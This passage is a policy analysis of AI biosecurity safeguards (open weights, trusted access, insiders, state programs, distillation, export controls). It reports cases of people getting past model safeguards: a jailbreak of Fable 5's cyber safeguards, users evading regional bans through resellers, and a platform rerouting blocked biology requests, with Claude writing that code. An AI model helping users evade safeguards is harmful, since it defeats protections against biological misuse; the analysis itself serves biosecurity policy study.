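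The US government has shown that it can test a foreign open model quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provided a public, official measurement within days of the model appearing at a Shanghai conference. A similar assessment of biological capabilities could report an overall result without publishing the test questions, and would be close to the monitoring that the NTIA recommended.

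### Open tools for specialists

Biological design tools raise a different problem because most of their developers are academic groups that routinely publish their work. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes RFdiffusion3, an open-source protein design system from the University of Washington that is about ten times as fast as its predecessor. Scientists use such tools to look for medicines. Transformer reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was openly available, so developers had not been holding back the more dangerous ones.

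The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained its genome model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. The published model performed poorly on those viruses, as its designers intended. This also made it less useful to researchers who might have used it to study them. The exclusion works only as long as nobody supplies the missing data. Viral genomes are easier to collect than the scattered know-how in a chatbot's training data, so exclusion is probably a weaker safeguard for a specialized genome model than filtering is for a language model.

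Current models also have scientific limits. *ViroBench* (Ouyang, Dong et al., 2026) tested 66 genome models on viral data and found that performance fell on viruses unlike those in training. A sequence that a model rated as likely would not necessarily function. A user would have to test designs in a laboratory, which limits these tools mainly to specialists.

AI agents may weaken that barrier. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) evaluated seven agents and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to operate them. This could lower the expertise a user needs, but producing a useful design takes much more than starting a tool, and RAND recommends testing separately whether agents can do it.

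The most common proposal is managed access, in which anyone can use low-risk tools but only verified researchers can use riskier ones. Transformer reports that NTI has recommended such tiers. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible measures by feasibility and impact, and its shortlist includes removing hazardous information from models and filtering the inputs and outputs of design tools. Such filters need a hosted tool, so a university group would have to run a service instead of posting files. Google DeepMind already limits access to AlphaFold 3 by requiring academics to request the weights. Managed access suits specialized tools better than chatbots, because specialized tools have fewer users and most of them belong to institutions that can vouch for them. It does little about a trained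 insider, who would pass the check.

### The value of openness and the price of delay

Supporters of open models say that restriction would give up large and certain benefits to prevent a speculative harm. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study how it works internally, which an outside user of a closed model can't do, and *Deep Ignorance* depended on researchers having full control of their models. People can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also keep a handful of companies from deciding who may do what. Fable 5's biology block lends some support to that last argument, because one company's decision cut working virologists off from the best public model overnight.

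*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a narrower objection. Many companies let customers retrain closed models, and researchers have removed refusals from those models too, so restricting downloads doesn't fix the underlying weakness. That is true, but a company can screen what its customers train on, monitor the retrained model and shut it down, none of which is possible once thousands of people have the weights.

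Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones without being monitored. Some developers of open models accept that there should be limits on release. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that "releasing weights indiscriminately is not a safe path forward", given how uncertain the balance between attack and defense is.

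Gopal and colleagues, some of whom make open-source software themselves, wrote that they "profoundly regret" their findings. They thought that the models of 2023 had probably not reached the point where openness does more harm than good, but that future models would. The main reason for caution before that point is that a developer can later publish a safe model it withheld, but can't withdraw a dangerous one it published.

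But delaying a release hinders research, and the benefit lasts only until somebody else publishes a similar model. Righetti estimated that an unprotected model able to coach people through laboratory work would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If withholding such a model kept that ability from the public for four months, it would prevent about 4,000 of those deaths, a benefit worth some $33 billion at the values US agencies use for preventing a death. This calculation favors restriction because it assumes that the model gives that much help and that closed models' safeguards stop everyone who tries to misuse them. If the model gives no more help than mid-2025 models appeared to, withholding it has almost no benefit and still hinders research.

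A restriction would also have to cover nearly every capable developer. If ten companies could publish a comparable model and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is about 35%. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so unless China agreed to a similar restriction, an American or European one would mainly change whose models people download. States might also steal or copy closed models, though that matters less for a lone novice.

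### Evidence for and against a restriction

The most informative experiment would fill the gap that critics found in 2023 by comparing three groups of novices at harmless laboratory tasks: one with only the internet, one with the best open model already available, and one with the new model after vetted testers had made it as capable as they could. If neither AI group did better than the internet group, there would be no case for restricting the model because of novices. If only the group with the new model did better, there would be a strong case for withholding it. If both AI groups did better by the same amount, withholding the new model would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on DNA screening and other defenses that work regardless of what an attacker has downloaded.

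Such trials take too long to run before every release, so developers need a quicker test to decide which models require one. OpenAI's worst-case exercise is the obvious candidate. Outsiders should repeat it, because a company that wants to publish a model has a reason not to push the test too hard. Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones, since an open model has to be safe without outside protection.

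Better evidence on filtering could make a restriction on releasing weights unnecessary. To provide it, someone would have to train a filtered model at the scale of Kimi K3 and show that skilled testers with web access could not restore the missing ability at a reasonable cost. If the filter failed at that scale, developers would have no known way to publish a highly capable model without this knowledge.

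Holding back a dangerous model until the federal DNA screening rules take full effect in October 2027 would achieve more than an equally long delay afterwards, because once the rules are in force, a novice would find it harder to buy what the model told them to order. A temporary restriction tied to such a defense would be easier to justify than a permanent one, and much easier to reverse if the trials found no effect.

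## What the safeguards do about trained scientists and insiders

Refusals, classifiers and limits on model weights all work by withholding help, and an expert insider may not need any. The standard example, the anthrax letters attributed to Bruce Ivins, predates chatbots by two decades. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Ivins, who had worked as a microbiologist at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

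In 2011 a National Research Council committee that reviewed the science at the FBI's request found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Justice Department replied that its case also rested on other facts, such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory before the mailings. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the FBI's testing methods. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. It later cleared him, and the government paid him a $5.8 million settlement.

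Ivins therefore remains unproven as the sender, but the argument about insiders doesn't depend on his guilt. On the FBI's account, the sender already had the training, the pathogen and a place to work, and handled anthrax as part of the job. Chatbot refusals and DNA order screening would not have stopped the attack, because the sender had no need to ask a chatbot for help or to order DNA.

A model could be more useful to an insider working outside their own specialty, since Ouagrham-Gormley found that skill with one pathogen transfers poorly to another. An insider could also consult a model instead of colleagues, whose curiosity is one of the few things likely to expose a secret project. The danger therefore depends on how much current models help a trained person and on whether anyone would notice.

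### Five cases from one company

The most detailed public account of trained scientists using a chatbot for worrying research comes from Anthropic, which described five cases in September 2026. All the people involved were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. It did not name the institutions or countries. In each case, someone had got around its ban on use from certain regions.

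| Who was involved | What they wanted help with | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers connected to a platform that served dozens of life scientists | A grant application on the chikungunya virus, for work at a military institute | Blocked every exchange about the application |
| One researcher, over several weeks and thousands of messages | Planning and data analysis for research on bird flu | Blocked this kind of work on stronger models, leaving only weak ones |
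| One customer of a reseller with more than a dozen customers | A grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox and mpox | Did not block it |
| A researcher in a state-supported program | A catalog of venom toxins, with new medicines as the stated goal | Let most of the work through, by design |
| A researcher in a national program | Redesigning several toxins on a computer, largely for stated medical purposes | Let most of the work through, by design |

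The chikungunya case shows that a successful block may achieve little against professionals. The classifier stopped the application, and Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. When the platform's operator returned, the platform's developer changed the service to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change and also helped edit the group's later research documents. Anthropic infers from those documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

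Anthropic counts the bird flu case as a partial success. The researcher could get help only from Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were not capable of expert-level biology. The company estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data, along with some ideas for studies. That estimate is Anthropic's own, but it is plausible given how weak the models were. Limiting someone to a weaker model gives them less useful help, even if they continue their work.

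In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan. The classifier was not triggered because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Opus 5 is also Fable 5's fallback for biology, so a professional stopped by the wide block may still get a good deal of useful work done.

The two toxin cases fell outside the classifier's purpose, which was to keep known, catastrophic weapons from novices. In one case, the researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague. That could indicate a secret program or a scientist protecting unpublished results. Anthropic banned both researchers' accounts for breaking its regional rules. The same work in Boston would have broken no regional rule, and the classifier would presumably have let it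 through there too.

This limits what the five cases show about insiders. False locations, shared accounts and a link to a military institute made the researchers look suspicious. A scientist at an American or European laboratory could log in under their own name from their own office. The cases are better evidence about state-linked research abroad, which Anthropic examined in a separate 30-day review.

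### Weapons research or ordinary science?

Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described the models as "being used to develop biological weapons", but Anthropic had written only that the work could support such development. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that nobody was openly announcing a plan to kill people, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced".

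Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, was even more cautious. He told the physician and journalist Céline Gounder that the pathogens involved cause disease in parts of the world today, so studying them is not suspicious in itself (Gounder, 2026, in *Anthropic report*). A military institute does not imply an offensive program either, since the US military studies infectious diseases that threaten its own troops. Military funding may soon become an even weaker sign of a project's purpose in the United States, because a new agreement could move up to $2 billion from the National Institutes of Health to the Pentagon.

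Koblentz acknowledged that hidden accounts can indicate a weapons program, but they could also belong to scientists who want the best tools for their careers and live in a country where Claude is blocked. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European counterparts. To tell the difference, Koblentz would look at a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons program. Chat logs contain only fragments of this evidence, so an AI company is poorly placed to make that judgment alone.

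Koblentz's argument fits the three virus cases better than the two toxin cases, where current public health threats explain less. Research done with an innocent motive can also be dangerous, because someone else could later misuse the results. But his reading is still the more careful one. If experts who know the history of weapons programs cannot classify these projects from several pages of description, a classifier that reads one message at a time is very unlikely to manage it.

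Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for finding the cases and publishing them, but said the bad news was that "those efforts were voluntary". No US government policy requires developers to assess advanced models for biological risks to national security. Gounder adds that no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier or to report what it caught. Inglesby argued in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks. California and the European Union already require some assessment or disclosure from the largest developers, so the complaint is mainly about US federal policy.

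Voluntary safeguards are especially weak against experts, who know enough to compare providers and judge the answers. The chikungunya platform had automated the search for a more permissive model. A novice could also switch models, but would be less able to tell whether the new one was giving good advice.

### What AI adds for someone already trained

In 2025, Anthropic's tests showed that its models were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By September 2026, the company could no longer give that assurance.

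Most of the evidence from human participants comes from written tasks. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the biologists gained 0.88 points out of ten for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, at least twice as much as the students. These gains could be due to chance, but they may be a sign that people who already understood the subject could make better use of the answers. Anthropic found a clearer gain when it tested biologists with doctorates for the Claude Mythos Preview system card in 2026. Those with AI averaged 64% of the available marks on a planning exercise, compared with 37% for those using only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

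*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Mythos Preview's documentation, reports that the model could save even experts substantial time. Time saved may be a better measure of expert uplift than the success rates researchers use for novices. A specialist who would have succeeded anyway might finish sooner, attempt a second project, or manage without a collaborator, and a trial that recorded only success would miss these effects.

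To assess Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic used expert testers, automated evaluations and an exercise that paired doctoral biologists with AI specialists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier in the company's safety policy. A model below that tier may still be useful to an expert. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that the less capable Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities "they could not find anywhere else".

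The finding on Mythos 5.1 also depends heavily on the company's judgment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the assessment of chemical and biological risk relies largely on subjective evidence, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent evaluation of it, although outsiders had reviewed the model for other dangers. The reviewers also wanted to know whether the model would have scored higher with more computing power per answer. Both points are reasonable. Experts' impressions can be informative, but outsiders can't check how the company drew its conclusion from them.

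Results from legitimate drug research show more directly what a specialist might gain. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets, a common first step in making a medicine, and sent the designs to two outside organizations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. At that rate, a laboratory would have to test about two designs to find one that works, instead of seven to ten. OpenAI tested its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, on unpublished genetic data from a gene therapy company. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's best of ten attempts beat 95% of past scores by human experts at predicting what sequences do, and about 84% at generating them. Counting only the best of ten attempts makes the model look better than a single attempt would. Neither company's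 result measures help with weapons, but both concern work that novices could hardly use.

AI can also mislead trained people. In a small study that Kevin Esvelt published in 2025, biologists with graduate training tried to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar organism. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, though the difference could have been chance. False statements by the models caused many of the errors. An insider working outside their own specialty might have the same trouble.

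Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of how much AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory. This gap is serious because Righetti assumes in a forecast that an AI coach would raise the share of doctorate holders who could make a virus from 20% to 40%, and no experiment supports the size or direction of that change. Detecting a difference that large on a harmless task would take about 160 people, 80 in each group, which is roughly the size of Active Site's trial with novices. Such a trial would be hard to run because the working biologists would have to give up weeks of their time. A less demanding study could give each biologist two unfamiliar but safe techniques, one with AI and one without, and record the hours they spent and the mistakes they caught.

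### How trusted access works

Anthropic concluded from its five cases that trusted access, which relaxes some blocks for vetted users, is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Anthropic sells this access, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its competitors have adopted the same approach.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a system in which approved users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, while the company still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. OpenAI has since built a larger program around GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for life scientists. It launched in April 2026 as a preview for business customers in the United States, with Amgen and Moderna among the first users. Since September 11, eligible organizations worldwide have been able to apply.

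According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, someone with authority to represent the organization completes a verification, then describes the research and the intended use. The preview's application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, also required a government ID check for this person. OpenAI reviews the application and decides what level of access the organization qualifies for. A verified owner or administrator must separately accept the terms and authorize activation. The organization then chooses which of its scientists can use the model, so the organization, rather than OpenAI, vets everyone except its representatives.

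The first level, Discovery, covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. The second, Research, covers what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and only a limited set of approved organizations can use its newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Discovery has stricter monitoring than Research, so the organizations OpenAI trusts most get the strongest models and lighter oversight. This makes sense if vetting has already removed the danger, but much less sense against an insider, who is likely to pass vetting.

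Organizations that want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's ordinary models can apply for a separate tier. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insider risk and a named person responsible for insider threats. Suggested controls include regular reviews of who has access and, where appropriate, background checks. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and may use the models only for the research in their approved application. Under another scheme, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI pays for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build defensive tools.

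Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it set up with the US government. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said that the first participants had enrolled, but that researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models. In September the company offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organizations. By November, life scientists could apply for access to its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but approved scientists get safeguards suited to professional research, while the other safeguards stay in place.

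Approved scientists gain more over a public Opus model on some tasks than on others. On a benchmark of scientific computing, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. On protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, scored 82.6%. For work like protein design, the choice of safeguards may therefore matter more than which model a scientist uses.

Mythos customers must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data and checks it automatically on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic says the customer will by default carry out any human review under this system. At OpenAI, data protection depends on each customer's product and agreement. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself switch on "zero data retention", in which the provider keeps no copy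 of the conversation.

### An insider with a valid account

Ivins would almost certainly have qualified for trusted access. He worked for one of the most respected biodefense laboratories in the world and had a genuine research purpose that he could have described accurately. The FBI relied on his expertise early in the investigation, when he helped analyze material from the attacks. In 2011 a panel of mostly medical experts, which had a court's permission to study his psychiatric records, concluded that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance. The Army could have found that information but had not pursued it, and an AI company would have been relying on the Army too.

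OpenAI's terms address this problem but leave most of the work to the customer. The customer declares that it has the right controls, and the main sanctions for a false declaration are loss of access and a legal claim. A large drug company may well have a department for insider threats. A university laboratory probably doesn't, and under OpenAI's academic plan the principal investigator or lab lead both applies for access and controls who gets it. If that person is the insider, nobody else in the laboratory is in a position to object.

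People who favor trusted access can reply that it can also deter misuse after vetting, because an approved scientist's questions are tied to a name and an employer, and a reviewer may read them. Deterrence may work better on a professional, who has far more to lose than the disturbed loner Amodei describes.

Knowing who a user is also lets reviewers compare a question with that person's work. Reviewers can infer little from a request about a dangerous virus if the user is anonymous, and not much more if the user is a virologist who studies that virus. The same request at least warrants a follow-up call if it comes from a scientist whose approved project is about plant enzymes. An employer can judge this better than an AI company because it knows what its staff should be working on. That is an argument for letting the employer, as the AI company's customer, do the human review, provided the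 reviewer doesn't report to the person under review.

This reply is sound, but it works best against careless insiders. A scientist whose official work is close to what they secretly want to do would not need to go outside the approved project. According to the FBI, Ivins was in that position. Thirty days of records also cover little of the years that some lone attackers spend preparing. Unless monitoring flags something early, or the company keeps suspicious material for longer, a reviewer would see only one month of a slow project at a time.

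Attackers are rare, which is as much a problem for reviewers as for classifiers. Righetti's central estimates are that about 150,000 biologists with doctorates have enough money to attempt an epidemic weapon and that 0.3 per million would try each year, or about one attempt every 22 years. If all of them had trusted accounts and reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of users a year, they would flag about 33,000 innocent scientists for each attacker. The ratio could be lower because the estimate leaves out attacks with agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax. But almost every flag would still be false, so a flag should lead to a short conversation with a biosafety officer rather than a ban or a police inquiry.

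Developers could test whether review works before relying on it. With an institution's agreement, they could ask a few approved scientists to drift from their declared projects towards a harmless subject that the monitoring system treats as forbidden, then record how many of them the reviewers noticed and how long that took. They could run the test separately in large companies and small university laboratories, and at both of OpenAI's levels of monitoring. The results would be more useful to a government than a list of the controls customers say they have.

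Even good review covers only what people ask the reviewed model. An insider who expected scrutiny could keep ordinary work on the trusted account and take other questions to an open model on a private computer. They would give up some capability, but their training would make up for part of it. Laboratory colleagues would then be best placed to notice, because they see who comes in at night and count what is in the freezer.

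## What the safeguards do about state weapons programs

In a state program, the colleagues who might otherwise notice an insider's secret project work on it themselves, often without knowing its purpose. The government pays them, equips their laboratories and can give them its own model if an American company turns them away. Refusals, classifiers and keeping model weights private may slow parts of such a program, but nobody has published evidence that they have. Export controls, intelligence sharing, deterrence and security against theft are aimed more directly at governments, and AI companies have a part in most of them.

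### Biopreparat and a treaty without inspectors

The Soviet organization Biopreparat shows how hard a weapons program can be to recognize, even from inside. Anthropic cites Ken Alibek, a microbiologist who became Biopreparat's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992. Alibek described scientists who learned the offensive purpose of their work only after promotion to an inner circle. Most researchers never reached that circle, so a classifier screening their questions for bad intent would have found none.

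The Soviet program also broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 with the Soviet Union as a member. President Yeltsin confirmed the program's existence only in April 1992. The treaty bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Legality therefore depends largely on purpose, and bacteria that are lawful in a vaccine institute may be unlawful in a weapons plant.

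No inspectorate checks whether states comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. The separate treaty on chemical weapons has one, which had carried out more than 500 inspections in China alone by 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Instead of accepting inspections, members of the biological treaty promise only to submit annual declarations, and about 110 of the 186 did so in 2024. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Biosecurity 2026*, their summary of a workshop at Livermore, that the treaty has "proven incapable" of dealing with suspicions about its most powerful members.

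### Which states the United States accuses

The U.S. State Department (2025) reviewed the countries suspected of having biological weapons programs one by one, eleven months before the U.S. intelligence community judged in 2026 that several states probably have offensive programs. The table compares the department's findings with each country's own position. Russia's position comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* and responds to an earlier edition of the department's report. China's comes from a 2020 defense paper that Buchanan and colleagues describe.

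| Country | US finding | How firm it is | The country's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive program that grew out of the Soviet one | Flat assessment, with a finding that Russia is violating the treaty | Called the 2021 report "information noise" |
| North Korea | Has a dedicated, national-level offensive program | Flat assessment, with a finding of violation | Declared in 1990 that it had nothing to report, and has declared nothing since |
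| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive use | Concerns about compliance; unknown whether leaders have ordered Iran to keep a weapons option open | Has declared some defensive studies but no biodefense program |
| China | Had a program until at least the late 1980s and has since done research with possible weapons uses | Concerns about compliance; too little information to say whether China eliminated the old program | Said it was not interested in developing offensive weapons |

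The public case against Russia is the strongest, because Moscow has admitted the Soviet program and never opened its military institutes. The State Department also points to costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons, though a defensive laboratory would need renovating too.

For the other countries, outsiders mostly have to rely on the department's judgment. Some participants in the Livermore workshop doubted how serious the threat was because so little public information supports the official findings. The American record, most notoriously the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons, gives them some reason for doubt. In 2005 the department also listed Cuba and Syria as possessing or pursuing biological arms, according to the Arms Control Association, but neither has an entry in the biological part of the 2025 report.

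A state might want biological weapons for something other than a pandemic. The workshop's participants generally agreed that state programs have traditionally threatened crops and livestock most, and that North Korea probably intends to spread biological weapons over large areas of South Korea in a major war. A company that tests its models only on human epidemics would learn little about either threat.

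### One researcher at a time

A classifier can slow a government scientist who uses a hosted American model. The clearest example is the bird flu researcher whom Anthropic's classifiers confined to weak models, though nobody has shown that the work was for a weapon. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, but intermediaries regularly provide access to people in countries it doesn't serve.

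Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Claude's help with the dual-use work ranged from organizing documents to speeding up the research itself. The company concludes that significant dual-use research goes on in these countries and that the people behind it routinely evade Anthropic's controls, but it doesn't take its findings as a sign that a Claude-assisted biological threat is imminent.

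The review can't show whether any of the 35 efforts belonged to a weapons program. Biopreparat's staff would have left much the same records, but so would the far more numerous government scientists who work on vaccines or cancer. Anthropic gives no number for the dual-use efforts and doesn't explain how it linked accounts to institutions. The review also can't count work done on another company's model.

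Cases involving conventional arms give better evidence of how a weapons program uses a chatbot, because the purpose is easier to see. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. In another case, a China-based defense researcher was running a second model on an internal network alongside Claude, and could have kept using it after a ban.

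A ban might hinder work in biology more than work on software, because finished software still works after the ban, while experiments keep producing new problems. But a state laboratory can take those problems to an open or domestic model, and its specialists can make up for some of the weaker model's mistakes.

### Copies of the model

A state can also benefit from a copy made by distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models to save money. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the largest campaign, which it says Alibaba ran.

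Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, even when the exchanges used to train it contain little biology. It also says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to a model distilled from Claude.

The second claim is true almost by definition for classifiers, since a model trained elsewhere has none unless its developer builds them. It is less clear for refusals, because a student model can learn to refuse from examples of refusals if its developer leaves them in the training data. The first claim is harder to assess because Anthropic's report gives no figures for it, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its work. If the claim is right, a biology classifier offers little protection against distillation, since the copier gains biological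 ability without asking about biology.

A classifier may still protect skills that someone copying a model has to ask about directly. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to extract Claude Fable 5's hacking ability and gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought the safeguards on both were weaker.

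Anthropic doesn't accuse Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Zhipu of working on biological weapons. But all four publish model weights, which a weapons institute can download as easily as anyone else.

A state that stole the weights would have the original model instead of an imitation, and it could run the model without a classifier and train away its refusals. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. AI is also making spies more effective. Anthropic describes a hacking operation, which it links to Russian espionage, that used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. The known targets were mostly ministries, embassies and drone makers, not AI companies.

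Securing a model's weights is the safeguard most clearly directed at states, since a lone novice has almost no chance of stealing the weights. It delays a state's access to the model's capabilities. If open models are only months behind, a state that steals the weights gains those months, plus whatever advantage the stolen model keeps in biology. That may matter a great deal to a program close to a result but very little to one that expects to work for another decade.

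### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department briefly barred the company from giving foreigners access to them, using national security export controls (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

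The government was concerned about hacking rather than biology. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine programming more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

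The controls proved that the US government can make a hosted model unavailable overnight. They would have been poorly targeted against a weapons program, because they affected allies and American customers as much as adversaries and could not affect a model that someone had already downloaded. Fable 5's classifier was also blocking nearly all biology requests at the time, so losing access made little further difference to a foreign biologist.

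Older export controls on laboratory equipment may matter more than AI safeguards. The U.S. State Department judges that China can probably use publicly available AI tools for weapons-related work, but probably can't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. If both judgments are right, losing access to this equipment would delay a Chinese program longer than losing access to AI tools. This fits Ouagrham-Gormley's preference for export controls. States also evade those controls, and AI can help them. Anthropic caught a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau using Claude to plan purchases of non-biological goods in breach of European trade restrictions.

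### What companies can tell governments

An AI company may do more against a state weapons program by providing intelligence than by blocking the program's work. Governments have few ways to see inside a foreign laboratory, while scientists tell chatbots about their experiments, funding and results. Anthropic argues that companies like itself will keep gaining threat information that even governments lack, and that early warning leaves time for diplomacy or, in extreme cases, law enforcement.

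When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant misuse and to share its threat reports before publishing them. It also offered designated agencies early access to test its most capable models and their safeguards. These are voluntary commitments by one company, and it made them just after the government had shut off its best products.

Blocking users can make them harder to monitor. A scientist whose requests a classifier keeps blocking may move to a model that no American company can monitor, as the chikungunya group partly did. The company has then withheld some help but can no longer see the project. Blocking a lone novice is usually still worthwhile, since the model's help may be all the novice has. The case for blocking a state program is less clear, because the program loses less from a block and monitoring it could reveal more. Without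 coaching a weapons program, a company could keep watching a suspect account by letting it ask harmless questions for a while instead of banning it at once.

Somebody in government also has to be able to use the warning. Buchanan and colleagues report that the United States has been standing down biosecurity institutions, including the White House function that coordinated them. A tip about a foreign grant application is of little use if no office is responsible for comparing it with satellite images, equipment purchases and secret intelligence.

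### Deterring a government

Because a government can find other ways to get help, many security specialists would rather convince it that an attack isn't worthwhile. RAND likewise found that states are hard to block but easier to deter. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, makes the fullest recent case for this approach. It argues that the traditional forms of deterrence, threatening punishment and denying an attacker success, are becoming insufficient as more people gain the ability to attack. It recommends that a country become so good at handling outbreaks that an adversary loses confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage.

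The report argues for measures covering the whole course of an outbreak. Better regulation of AI models, DNA orders and laboratories would prevent some attacks, and constant monitoring of wastewater and genetic sequences would catch others early. Investigators would work out where the outbreak came from and whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. A "warm start", with vaccine makers and clinical trials ready in advance, would limit the harm, and a domestic drug supply would keep the country from depending on a rival in a crisis. The report also proposes a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically. It would make FELIX, a US intelligence research program on detecting signs of genetic engineering, a permanent service.

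Most of this is close to the deterrence by denial that Guerra recommends, despite the new name. Nearly all of it would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if no state ever attacked. The US Army has its own version, a strategy for being able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035, described in *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it* (Tucker, 2026). An enemy has less reason to infect an army that can keep fighting, but 2035 is a long way off given how fast AI is changing.

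Punishment depends on attribution (identifying who was responsible), and AI could help the attacker as well as the investigator. Participants in the Livermore workshop expected states to use biological weapons covertly, and thought AI could speed up both detection and attribution. But Buchanan and colleagues also report that AI, automation and the spread of biotechnology are creating blind spots. Investigators looking for signs of engineering may not recognize the products of a new design method. Mauroni suggests that a state could also avoid engineering altogether. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya, which already circulates naturally, would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak.

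When only a few governments can make a sophisticated weapon, an attack with one has few plausible suspects. If AI lets small groups make one too, a government that uses such a weapon can blame them. Safeguards built to stop novices may therefore also constrain states, by keeping the list of suspects short. The effect is probably modest, because capable open models weaken it and because investigators can struggle even with a short list. The FBI, for example, took years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters.

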